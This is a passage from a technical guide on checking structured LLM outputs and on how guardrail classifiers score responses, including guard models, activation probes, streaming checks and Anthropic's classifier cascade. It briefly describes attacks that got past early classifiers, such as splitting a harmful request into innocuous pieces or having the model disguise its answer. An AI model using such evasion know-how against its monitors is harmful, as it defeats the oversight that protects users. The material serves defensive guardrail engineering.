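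Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) found the same pattern in *LLMStructBench*, using 22 open models and 995 synthetic emails. When they added enforcement to a prompt that already contained the schema, complete failures fell from 1,597 to 18. Missing keys and values fell from 2,879 to 1,169, but wrong values and superfluous keys rose from 14,171 to 20,652. Part of that rise comes from outputs that were unreadable without enforcement and so had no values to count. The number of fully correct outputs hardly changed, going from 7,791 to 7,646.

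### Errors in the answer keys

All these figures depend on answer keys, which contain mistakes. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) report substantial errors in every public benchmark for structured output that they reviewed. One key labels the date of an examination as a date of birth. Another gives the end date of a lease as "five years". Scoring against these keys penalizes correct answers and rewards answers that repeat the mistakes. Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, which develops software for detecting such errors, but they print the faulty entries so that readers can check them.

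Singh and colleagues checked samples of their text records and estimated that about 3% still contained an error after review. These errors are far too few to explain why the best model missed 17% of values, but they do make small differences between models unreliable, such as the half-point gap between GLM-4.7 in first place and GPT-5.4 in third.

OrderBench avoids clerical errors because code generates its answer key from fixed rules, but some of those rules are debatable. When a customer asks for a vegan option and then orders a burger with extra cheese, the key requires the model to ask for clarification. A model that rejected the order would fail, although many restaurants might accept either response. None of these benchmarks covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may make fewer errors.

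### Content checks, from cheapest to most expensive

A content check tests the values in an output against facts, records or rules of the application. Running the fast, exact checks first makes sense because they can stop a bad output before the application runs slower ones. Goh and Mueller give an example of what each check can find. An invoice dated February 12, 2024 records a payment of $1,530.00, but the model's output gives the date as 2024-02-31 and the amount as 1530.50.

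Range checks and cross-field rules use only the output. They catch the date, because February never has 31 days. They can also catch a discount above 100%, a contract that ends before it starts or a total that differs from the sum of its parts. They take almost no time to run, and most of the effort goes into writing the rules and keeping them current. These checks don't catch the wrong amount, because 1530.50 is an ordinary sum.

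A lookup compares values with the system of record, the database that the business treats as authoritative. If the company has a record of the payment, the lookup finds the 50-cent difference. With schema enforcement, the models in OrderBench accepted 51.7% of the orders for unavailable items. A menu lookup would stop any output that named a dish the restaurant doesn't sell, but would miss one where the model had substituted a real dish. Each lookup requires a database query and access to complete, up-to-date data.

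Often there is no existing record to check against, because the extraction is meant to create one. The application can instead compare each value with the source text. A simple search would show that the figure 1530.50 appears nowhere in the invoice. The comparison has to tolerate differences in formatting. In Chavan's tests, 10 of 23 apparent content errors disappeared once the scoring ignored case, spacing and punctuation, and so treated "TechCorp Inc." and "TechCorp Inc" as the same.

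Finding a value in the source doesn't prove that it belongs in the field where the model put it. In one of Goh and Mueller's examples, GPT-4.1-mini extracted "us" as a location from a sentence about an investor that could sell "its stake in us". A text search would have found the word and accepted it. The search also fails on values the model has to work out, such as the expiry date of a policy that is "valid for 1 year". Code can recalculate some of these, but others require a judgment about meaning.

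For such judgments, an application can ask a second model how likely each field is to be correct. Goh and Mueller's method, CONSTRUCT, sends a checking model five simultaneous requests with different instructions. One asks for a score for the whole output, two for a score for every field, and two for a list of suspect fields followed by an overall score. CONSTRUCT averages the results into a score between 0 and 1 for each field and for the whole output. In the invoice example, the date scored 0.03 and the amount 0.16, while the correct vendor and currency scored 0.99 and 0.98.

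Goh and Mueller tested the method on outputs from five models across four datasets. It distinguished wrong fields from correct ones better than scoring all the fields in one request or each field in a separate request. Scoring whole outputs by their average token probability gave inconsistent results, and some providers don't reveal token probabilities.

CONSTRUCT requires five extra model calls per output, and the checking model makes mistakes too. In one of the published examples, the extracted direction was "NE Northeast" where the answer key had "Northeast", yet the field scored 0.75, so a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted it. A score of 0.75 also doesn't mean a 75% chance of being right, because Goh and Mueller designed the scores to rank fields rather than to estimate probabilities.

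Human review is the slowest and most expensive check. It suits fields with low scores and decisions with serious consequences. Goh and Mueller describe companies in which people handle the 1% to 5% of cases where the model is least trustworthy. That share is enough only if few outputs contain errors. On a dataset with 56 types of personal information, GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right but got every field right in only 46% of documents. If errors were independent, the figure would be lower still:

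0.979⁵⁶ ≈ 0.30

The actual figure is higher because errors cluster in difficult documents. Even so, if people reviewed and corrected 5% of the documents, at least 49% of the full set would still contain an error. Reviewing individual fields is a better use of people's time than reviewing whole documents, since the average document has only about 1.2 wrong fields out of 56. But this works only if reviewers can use the scores to find the wrong fields.

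### Rejecting, asking again and repairing

When a content check fails, the application can reject the output, ask the model again, or repair the value itself. The right choice depends on where the correct value can come from.

Repair is safe when it changes only the form of a value and only one reading is possible. For example, code can remove spaces around an order number or turn `"4.98"` into 4.98. Repair becomes risky when the code has to guess what the model meant. Suppose the model returns 31 February 2024 for an invoice dated 12 February. Some date libraries convert this to 2 March without reporting an error. The new date is still wrong, but because it is a real date that passes every range check, the repair hides the model's mistake.

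The refund of 480 poses a similar problem. Code could lower it to 48, the price of the kettle, but the message to the customer might still promise 480. The model might also have confused this order with another, in which case 48 would be wrong too.

A wrong guess in a safety-critical field can injure someone. A repair to the satay order might remove the peanut sauce, but another ingredient in the noodles could contain peanuts. Li recommends that applications fail closed when a check fails, which here means withholding the order, and that they ask for clarification on safety-critical fields instead of repairing them automatically.

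Asking the model again helps when the input contains the answer and the model overlooked it. The error message can name the field and the rule it broke, but it should not supply the value that would pass. If the message includes the refund limit of 48, the model may write 48, which will pass the check whether or not it is the right refund.

If the input lacks the answer, the application should ask the customer, because a retry only gives the model another chance to invent an answer. For example, it should ask when a customer orders a burger with pineapple, which isn't available at the OrderBench restaurant. The application should reject a request when no change to the output would make it acceptable, such as a request for a refund on someone else's order.

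### Leaving room for "unknown"

A required field can lead the model to invent a value when the input doesn't contain one. OpenAI promises that strict mode prevents values outside an enum (a fixed list of allowed values), but a value from the list can still be wrong.

Output can fit its schema and still contain a placeholder instead of an answer. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, gives default rules for required fields that the model can't extract. In a text field the model should write `#`, and in an enum it should generally choose the first value on the list. A program can recognise a lone `#` as a placeholder, but it can't determine whether the first value on a list is a default or a genuine answer.

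*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured the effect by asking thirteen models how people had reacted to a social media post. The models saw the number of likes (12,400) and replies (870) but not the text of any reply, so any description of the replies was invented. Usman asked for the answer in prose, in a schema that allowed an escape value such as "insufficient evidence" or `null` for every field, and in a schema that required concrete values. The table gives the share of responses with invented content.

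| Model | Prose | Schema with escape value | Schema without escape value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight other open models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

When GPT-5.5 answered in prose, it reported that it had no evidence, and it invented an answer only when the schema left no way to report this. The low figures for Haiku and Opus in the last column came mostly from refusals in prose, which would crash a program expecting JSON. An instruction in the prompt was a weak substitute for an escape value. In a smaller test, Usman told six models not to infer sentiment, but the instruction had no effect on four of them when the schema lacked an escape value.

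Models are most likely to invent content in enums and lists with a minimum length. In a second test, GPT-5.5 filled in a form about a support call that nobody had transcribed. It invented the customer's sentiment in all 20 trials, usually from details such as the ticket's priority, because the field accepted only values from a list. It never invented a quotation, because that field accepted free text, so the model could write that no quote was available.

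For the refund assistant, the schema could allow `null` for the order number and the refund and add a status:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": ["string", "null"] },
    "status": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["decided", "needs_information", "declined"]
    },
    "refund": { "type": ["number", "null"], "minimum": 0 },
    "message": { "type": "string" }
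  },
  "required": ["order_id", "status", "refund", "message"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

If a customer forgets to give an order number, the model can now write `null` and ask for it in the message. A refund of zero means the assistant decided not to pay, while `null` means it made no decision. The "declined" status separates refusals from refunds of zero. A cross-field rule should require `refund` to be `null` unless the status is "decided".

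The schema should also allow only one way to mark a missing value. When Brach and colleagues compared the original outputs in their dataset with new ones from GPT-5-nano, 22.5% of the changed values differed only because the originals had the text "NA" where the new outputs had `null` or an empty value. A program that looks for `null` would store "NA" as if it were a name or a price.

A model may not use an escape value even when the schema offers one. Gemma had two ways to avoid accepting the satay order and used neither. Usman also ran five open models under a token mask that allowed the escape values. None used one in any of its 40 trials for sentiment, themes or quotations, the three fields that described the missing replies. Even without a mask, six of the nine open models in Usman's main test invented content in every trial with escape values in the schema, and a seventh did so in 39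 of 40.

*Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) found a related problem when models choose which software tool to call. Three small Qwen3 models received requests in English and Korean and had to pick one of ten tools or answer "None". In four of the six combinations of model and language, restricting the output to those eleven choices made the models less accurate, by up to 29.5 percentage points, at recognising when no tool was suitable. But the restriction improved their choice of tool when one was suitable. Part of the loss came from limiting the answer to one line, which left no room for an explanation, rather than from the list of choices.

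Developers therefore need to test an escape value on the model they plan to use. The test set should include inputs without the answer, to check whether the model invents one, and inputs with it, to check whether the model answers "unknown" too readily. *ExtractBench* (2026) counts these errors separately, as hallucination when the model supplies a value missing from the source and as omission when it leaves out a value the source contains. A single accuracy figure would combine the two errors, although a kitchen should respond differently to an invented allergy status than to a missing one.

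## How guardrail classifiers judge a response

Content checks can compare a refund with an order, but ordinary code can't reliably tell whether the message to the customer is abusive or dangerous. A search for forbidden phrases would flag both "never repair the kettle while it is plugged in" and advice to repair it while it is plugged in. A guardrail classifier scores the text by its meaning instead. Many current classifiers are guard models, which are language models trained further to classify text.

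### How a guard model produces a score

Many open guard models follow the pattern of Meta's Llama Guard. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, fine-tuned a language model with seven billion parameters on about 10,500 exchanges that Meta's own testers had labelled. For each verdict, the software fills in a template with four parts:

1. the task, which is to check either the user's messages or the assistant's
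2. the policy, as a numbered list of categories with descriptions of what each allows and forbids
3. the conversation
4. the output format

The guard then outputs "safe" or "unsafe". If the output is "unsafe", the guard adds the codes of the violated categories on a new line. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The response is unsafe under the category for criminal planning, even though the request is safe.

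Both words are single tokens in Llama Guard's vocabulary, so the software can read a score from the probabilities at one position. Suppose that for the kettle message the guard gives "safe" a probability of 0.70, "unsafe" 0.28 and all other tokens together 0.02. Comparing only the two verdicts gives

score = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe)) = 0.28 / 0.98 ≈ 0.29

*C-SafeGen* (2026) instead defines risk as one minus the probability of "safe", which is 0.30 here. The two formulas diverge when the guard assigns much of its probability to other tokens, so a threshold chosen for one may not suit the other.

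A program that accepts the more likely word is in effect using a threshold of 0.5. The kettle message would pass at that threshold, but a threshold of 0.25 would flag it. Some software doesn't let the developer change the threshold. For example, Mozilla.ai's wrapper for Llama Guard 3 searches the guard's output for "unsafe" and returns no score, according to its documentation page, *Llama Guard*.

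Inan and colleagues also trained the guard to follow the list of categories in the template. In some training examples they deleted the violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so the guard could not memorise them. An operator can therefore remove a category that doesn't apply, or run the guard once per category to get a separate score for each.

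### Guard models in 2026

In October 2026, *UniGuard* (2026) still compared its new guard with Llama Guard 3, which has 14 hazard categories. Other guards have similar designs but different verdict formats. *DARWIN* (2026) lists the rules for reading the verdicts of six of them. ShieldGemma outputs "Yes" or "No", and Granite Guardian 4.1 outputs a score of "yes" or "no". In both cases, "yes" means unsafe. YuFeng-XGuard outputs a risk code, which is `sec` for safe text. A developer who replaces one guard with another has to change the parser too, or the program might treat "yes" as approval.

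Qwen3Guard, which comes in three sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, adds a "controversial" label for text that some policies would allow and others forbid. Its developers trained a stricter and a looser model on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, then applied the label where the two disagreed (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). Operators can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

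Some guards can't check responses. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open guard with 2,940 subcategories of content, far more than most, but its first release checks only the user's request. Other guards, such as AgentDoG in *UniGuard*'s comparison, go beyond messages and look for risks in a sequence of tool calls and their results.

### Fixed policies and policies supplied at run time

A classifier with a fixed policy learns from examples that people or other models have labelled as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier has to infer the rules from what these examples have in common, without being given the policy itself. Such classifiers are fast and cost little to run, and with tens of thousands of good examples they can be more accurate than a model that reasons from the written policy. But changing the policy requires new labels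 and more training. If the shop decides its assistant must no longer recommend home repairs, a standard guard will still accept sensible repair advice because its categories don't cover this rule.

Other guards take the policy as input each time they run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard receives a policy and a text, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict. The shop could add its rule about repairs by editing the policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria for safe and unsafe content, and examples close to the boundary. The guard can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early tests suggested that 400 to 600 worked best. Putting several policies in one prompt slightly reduced accuracy. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced ready-made policies in this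 format, which OpenAI has published since March 2026.

This flexibility means each verdict takes more compute. *LPG* (2026) notes that the guard has to read a potentially long policy and work out which clauses apply. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning used up to 16% of total compute in some of its launches. To use less, it first runs small classifiers that flag content in sensitive subject areas and sends only that content to the reasoning model. It also sometimes runs the reasoning in the background so the user doesn't have to wait. OpenAI can still intervene later, but the user may already have read the response.

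Some products combine a built-in policy with settings for each application. SingGuard has a default list of more than 80 risk types, which operators can shorten, extend or replace without retraining, according to *SingGuard* (2026). The platform in *OpenGuardrails* (2025) allows each request to specify its own categories and threshold.

### General models as judges

A developer can also ask a general-purpose model to judge the response. This requires no training data and works with any rule the developer can put into words. However, each verdict requires a call to a model that is usually much larger than a dedicated guard, and it is hard to tell from an overall verdict in free text how the model weighed the rules.

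*PL-Guard* (2026) breaks the decision into smaller questions. A local model answers "True" or "False" to each one, and written rules combine the probabilities of those two tokens into a risk score. For example, the shop might flag any message that gives repair instructions without telling the customer to unplug the appliance. If the model gives these two conditions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the software treats them as independent, the risk is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The shop can see which answer caused a flag, but each question adds computation, and the method requires access to token probabilities.

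### Guards that reason before the verdict

A reasoning guard writes out an analysis before its verdict. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) compared the speed of two guards for text and images. The reasoning guard wrote about 238 tokens and took 10.12 seconds per verdict. Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, produced a score in a single pass and took 67.6 milliseconds, which is about 150 times faster.

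The two were about equally accurate on responses, though the reasoning guard did better on requests. When Na reran the reasoning guard on the same text, its verdict changed in only 2.5% of text cases, which suggests that the wording of the analysis rarely mattered. These results come from one reasoning guard and one group of benchmarks with familiar kinds of harm. OpenAI finds reasoning most useful for new risks and for subtle distinctions that smaller classifiers handle badly, so reasoning may help more when a policy is unfamiliar.

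Reasoning also made the score less useful. In Na's tests, 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were almost exactly 0 or 1, probably because the guard had already reached a verdict in its analysis. Moving the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 would therefore change very few decisions.

### Probes on the answering model

All the guards above have to process the conversation again after the answering model has already done so. A probe reuses the answering model's work. For every token, each layer of that model computes a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

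P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The number it converts here is the probe's logit.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculated that a probe on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion. In their tests, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 detected attacks almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

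A probe is trained on one model's activations, so a new model needs a new probe. Customers who use a model through an API generally can't read its activations, so the shop could build a probe only if it ran the refund assistant's model itself. *ProbGuard* (2026) describes an alternative that uses the answering model's token probabilities instead of its activations.

### Judging a response together with its request

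A classifier that receives only the response can miss harm that depends on the request, and Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers had this limitation. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wrote a "constitution" of rules describing permitted and forbidden content, and used language models to generate training examples from it. They trained one classifier to check requests and another to check responses without the requests. Cunningham and colleagues later found two kinds of attack that exploited this separation. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces that each looked harmless. Others had the model disguise its answer so that only someone who knew the request would understand it.

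Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier. It scores the request, then scores the response alongside the request, in batches of tokens as the model writes it. The existing input classifier could do this without special training. Attackers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but the classifiers needed 50% more compute because a larger model had to check the response.

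Including the request can also cause errors. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired the same 250 safe responses with a safe request and then with an unsafe one, and ran several guards to classify the response. When the request was unsafe, the share of responses judged unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3. These guards' verdicts on the response apparently depended partly on the request, so in live use they might flag a polite refusal because the user had asked for something harmful.

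The shares hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for requests and responses. The original Llama Guard also words the two tasks differently, so the 21-point rise for its successor suggests that different wording is not always enough. Lek and colleagues' guard, LLaDA-Guard, compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" explain the response's words. Its share rose by 6 points, but it needs several passes per verdict. A developer can repeat this test by pairing the assistant's refusals with the requests that caused them.

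### Scoring a response while the model writes it

A classifier can check streamed text after every token, but judging fragments can make its verdicts unstable, according to *SentGuard* (2026). The SentGuard system instead checks whole sentences and holds each one in a buffer until the guard approves it.

An ordinary guard model is expensive to use this way because it has to read the response again at each check. Suppose the software resubmits the text after every 32 tokens. For a response of 1,024 tokens, the guard processes

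32 + 64 + 96 + … + 1,024 = 16,896 tokens

or 16.5 times the length of the response. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. Qwen3Guard's streaming version avoids this by keeping its earlier computation and scoring each new token once. Its average result on benchmarks was about two points lower than that of the version that reads complete responses.

A streaming score, given before the response is finished, can mean either that the text so far is harmful or that the finished response probably will be. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) takes the second approach and trains a guard to forecast the harm in likely continuations. Such a guard can stop a response before anything harmful appears, but it risks stopping one that would have ended safely.

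To mark the point where a response becomes harmful, Qwen3Guard's developers cut each unsafe training example after successive tokens and had several models continue it. A token counted as the start of the harm if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a large model also judged the text up to that point unsafe. The second condition kept a harmless opening from being marked merely because models often continued it unsafely.

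### Why one high score should not stop a response

A streaming classifier has hundreds of chances to make a mistake in one response. Suppose that it wrongly scores one harmless token in 1,000 above the threshold, and that these errors are independent. The probability of at least one false alarm in a harmless response of 500 tokens is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Qwen3Guard flags a response only after two consecutive tokens score as unsafe or controversial. Under the same assumptions, this reduces the probability to about 0.05%. The real improvement is smaller because neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so errors tend to occur together.

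Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's logits over 16 tokens during training. If 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 6, that one token corresponds to a probability of 99.8%. The average is (15 × −4 + 6) / 16 ≈ −3.4, which corresponds to 3%. In live use, they instead use a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the software then needs to store only one number.

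Smoothing delays the response to real harm. If the previous 16 tokens all had a logit of −4 and every new token has a logit of 2, the 16-token average doesn't rise above zero until the eleventh new token.

Training a probe for streaming is also difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful response and a safe one may begin with the same harmless sentence. If every token counted equally in training, the conflicting labels would push the probe's score for that sentence towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give more weight to the tokens the probe already scores as most harmful. The probe can then give the opening a low score without a large penalty, but a confident false alarm in a safe response incurs a large one.

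### What the user has already seen

Without a buffer, a block stops only the text that has not yet reached the user. In a test of Qwen3Guard on 813 responses, about 86% of the time the first flagged token fell within the sentence where people had marked the start of the harm. Even then, the user could have read the beginning of that sentence. A sentence buffer prevents this but delays each sentence.

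Na ran ResponseGuard after every sentence. It stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished and withheld 87.7% of their text. At the same threshold, it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers, which would make most chat assistants unusable. Na chose this threshold to stop harm early, and a live service would need one that interrupts fewer harmless answers.

For exact rules, such as a ban on revealing a particular password, a streaming check can work as well as a check on the full response. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes such a method for a narrow set of text rules. The method can't recognise a paraphrase, so it complements a classifier rather than replacing it.

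The code that stops the stream needs testing as well. In trials of the first Constitutional Classifiers, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a response. Sharma and colleagues initially mistook one resulting report for a successful attack on the classifier.

The refund assistant can avoid part of the problem because its schema puts the refund before the message. The program can check the refund amount before it displays any text, then send the message through a streaming classifier.

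### The Constitutional Classifiers++ cascade

A cascade checks every response with a lightweight classifier and sends only the suspicious-looking ones to a classifier that uses more compute. The operator can set a low threshold at the first stage because a high score there leads to a closer check rather than a block.

In the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, a linear probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes its response. If the score exceeds a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too. The system then combines the two logits:

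final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a logit of 1.5 and the classifier gives it −4. The final logit is 0.825 − 1.8 = −0.975, a probability of about 27%. If the classifier had given it 3, the final logit would be 0.825 + 1.35 = 2.175, or about 90%. The classifier can therefore override a high score from the probe or reinforce it.

The probe and the classifier make less similar errors than two separate classifiers do, which helps explain why combining them improved detection. The exact weight given to each seems to matter little, since equal weights worked almost as well in an earlier test. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal activations.

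The researchers tested the system on live traffic in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where it recorded verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The table compares the compute used by the four systems they studied, scaled so that the original pair of classifiers equals 100.

| System | Relative compute |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 |
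| One exchange classifier on all traffic | 150 |
| Small classifier on all traffic, larger one on about 10% | 27.8 |
| Probe on all traffic, classifier on about 5.5% | 3.5 |

The final system uses about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute. A simple formula explains much of the saving:

cost per exchange = cost of first stage + share escalated × cost of second stage

In the cascade without a probe, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the larger one. If the larger one uses 1 unit, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. A probe uses almost no compute, so the total falls to about 0.055 × 1 = 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43. This matches the drop from 27.8 to 3.5 in the table. Part of the remaining saving came from an updated version of the larger classifier, which by itself needed only a third of the compute.

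Anthropic says the new system would add roughly 1% to the compute used to run the assistant on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7%.

A cascade can't flag anything that its first stage doesn't escalate. If a probe escalated 95% of harmful exchanges and the second stage flagged 90% of those, the whole system's recall would be 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. Anthropic's system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A shop that wanted to detect insults or leaked addresses could copy the design but would need its own training data.

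### Verdicts that follow a schema

A guard model's verdict is also model output that a program has to parse. Mozilla.ai's wrapper treats any text without the word "unsafe" as safe, so it would let a response through if the guard's answer were empty or garbled. Schema-constrained generation prevents most such answers, but the program should also record the allowed mass at the verdict and treat a very low value as a failed check.

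OpenAI's guide describes verdicts of increasing detail. The shortest is a single 0 or 1, which suits cases where speed matters most. A longer one names the violated category, and the longest adds the rule numbers, a confidence level and a short rationale. The shop could use this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "verdict": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["safe", "unsafe", "unclear"]
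    },
    "categories": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["abuse", "personal_data", "dangerous_advice"]
      }
    },
    "rule_ids": { "type": "array", "items": { "type": "string" } },
    "confidence": { "type": "string", "enum": ["low", "medium", "high"] }
  },
  "required": ["verdict", "categories", "rule_ids", "confidence"],
  "additionalProperties": false
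}
```

The fixed list of categories lets the program handle a leaked address differently from an insult, and the rule numbers show a reviewer which part of the policy the guard applied. The guard can return "unclear" instead of guessing. A cross-field rule should require at least one category for an unsafe verdict and allow none for a safe one. If the developer wants the guard to reason inside the JSON, a rationale field should come before the verdict. The gpt-oss-safeguard models reason in a separate channel first, so their rationale can come last.

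The guard generates the value in the confidence field as text, just as it generates the risk score from 0 to 100 in one of the prompt formats that *SafePyramid* (2026) reproduces. Neither value is the probability the model assigned to its verdict. If the software can read that probability, it should calculate the score from it and store the result in a separate field outside the guard's schema. The developer also needs to check how the guard's tokenizer splits the verdict words, because "unsafe" may be one token in one model and two in another.

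## Testing a guardrail classifier and choosing its threshold

The right threshold for a guardrail classifier depends on how many harmful responses it misses, and how many acceptable ones it flags, at each setting. Published scores can help a team draw up a shortlist, but they vary so much with the test data that the team also needs a test of its own:

1. Write the policy.
2. Collect harmful, ordinary benign and hard benign responses.
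3. Have two people label each response.
4. Measure errors separately for each category and language.
5. Ask experts to attack the classifier.
6. Choose a threshold.
7. Run the classifier on live traffic without acting on its verdicts.

### The policy and the test set

Without a written policy, two people can disagree about whether a response is harmful without either being wrong. The refund assistant's policy might forbid abuse, dangerous advice and the disclosure of personal data. It also has to state what is allowed, such as repeating a customer's own address to that customer. For *GuardSet-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents and generated test items for each, so they could trace a guard's failures to particular rules.

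The test set needs three kinds of response:

| Kind | Example from the refund assistant | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | "Leave the kettle plugged in while you open the base." | Recall |
| Ordinary benign | "Your refund is on its way." | False alarms on everyday traffic |
| Hard benign | "Never open the base while the kettle is plugged in." | False alarms on safe text about a dangerous subject |

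The two benign groups need separate false-positive rates. Suppose a guard flags 2% of ordinary benign responses and 30% of hard ones. A test set with equal numbers of each gives a combined rate of 16%. But if hard cases make up 5% of benign live responses, the live rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%.

Hard benign items can be made from harmful ones. Kang and colleagues had a language model rewrite each unsafe item so that it kept the subject but complied with the rule. Polite refusals of harmful requests are also hard benign items, since several guards flag them. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested guards for text, images, audio and video with two other kinds of harmless item. Some borrowed the wording of known attacks, and others replaced the content with a placeholder, such as a blank image or a repeated mask word, so that a guard had no evidence for flagging them.

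The test items should be responses, together with the requests that produced them if the guard will receive both. Many public comparisons use requests alone. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* tested guards on 7,232 prompts and left the assistant's response empty.

Harmful responses are hard to collect because a well-trained assistant rarely writes them. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, generated theirs with a model that had almost no safety training, and found that synthetic data can favour some guards. In an early run of their benchmark, a small Mistral model, ministral-3b, detected about 97% of harmful requests and scored far above the other systems. The generator was also a Mistral model, and the researchers suspected that ministral-3b was responding to statistical traces of the generator's style. After an unrelated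 model paraphrased the 380 synthetic harmful requests, ministral-3b's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. A team that generates its own test responses should therefore avoid using a model related to the guard, or mix in text from people and other models.

### Labels and label errors

Two people should label each response independently and then discuss the ones on which they differ. Simple agreement overstates how well they understand the policy, because two raters who mark most responses as acceptable will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

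κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each mark 20% of responses as harmful and agree on 90% of all responses. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69. A low kappa usually means the policy needs clearer wording.

Kappa can also reveal problems with labels taken from existing datasets. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven public datasets and had two models from different companies relabel 150 sampled items. The models agreed closely with the original labels overall, with kappas of 0.89 and 0.87. On the 25 items from a dataset called Aegis, those kappas were only 0.68 and 0.61, although the models agreed with each other at 0.91. The Aegis items were apparently not ambiguous, so their original labels probably followed a different standard or contained mistakes.

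*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) reports the same difficulty. Translating labels from nine datasets into one set of categories introduced noise, so the researchers relabelled everything. In the first stage, they accepted a label only if three language models agreed on both the verdict and the category. A team that kept only such unanimous items would have fewer label errors but also fewer borderline cases, so its guard would score better in testing than in use.

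When harm is rare, a few label errors can badly distort measured recall. In the earlier table of 1,000 responses, the guard flagged 16 of the 20 harmful ones and 5% of the 980 acceptable ones. Suppose raters had wrongly marked 1% of the acceptable responses, about 10, as harmful. The guard would flag perhaps one of those 10, so its measured recall would be about 17 of 30, or 57%, instead of 80%.

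Rechecking a guard's apparent errors helps only if the team also rechecks its apparent successes. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviews the prompts labelled harmful that its guard seemed to miss and concludes that most were mislabelled. That may be right, but a review limited to failures can only raise the guard's score, and some of the verdicts counted as correct may rest on wrong labels too.

### How many items the test needs

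For a margin of error m at 95% confidence, the number of items is approximately

n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / m²

where r is the rate the team expects to find. Recall requires that many harmful items, and the false-positive rate requires that many benign ones.

| Expected rate | Margin of error | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of 80% | ±5 points | 246 |
| Recall of 90% | ±5 points | 139 |
| Recall of 90% | ±3 points | 385 |
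| Recall of 90% | ±1 point | 3,458 |
| False-positive rate of 5% | ±1 point | 1,825 |
| False-positive rate of 1% | ±0.5 points | 1,522 |

These numbers apply to each group the team wants to measure separately. Three harm categories in two languages make six groups, which need 6 × 139 = 834 harmful items for a margin of 5 points. At a prevalence of 2%, the shop would have to read about 42,000 live responses to find that many, so teams write or generate most of their harmful items. The formula also assumes that items are independent, and twenty rewordings of one response provide little more information than the original.

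If the guard makes no errors, the formula misleadingly gives a margin of zero. Zero errors in n items are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3/n. Several systems in BELLS-O flagged none of its 300 benign responses, so their true false-positive rate on similar responses could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 1,000 false alarms a day at 100,000 responses a day. Waibl and colleagues ran the content tests five times, which shows how much a system's verdicts vary between runs but adds no new items.

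Two guards that have judged the same items are easier to compare, because only the items on which they disagree matter. Suppose guard A catches 30 harmful items that B misses, and B catches 12 that A misses. McNemar's test, which Waibl and colleagues used, divides the squared difference by the number of disagreements:

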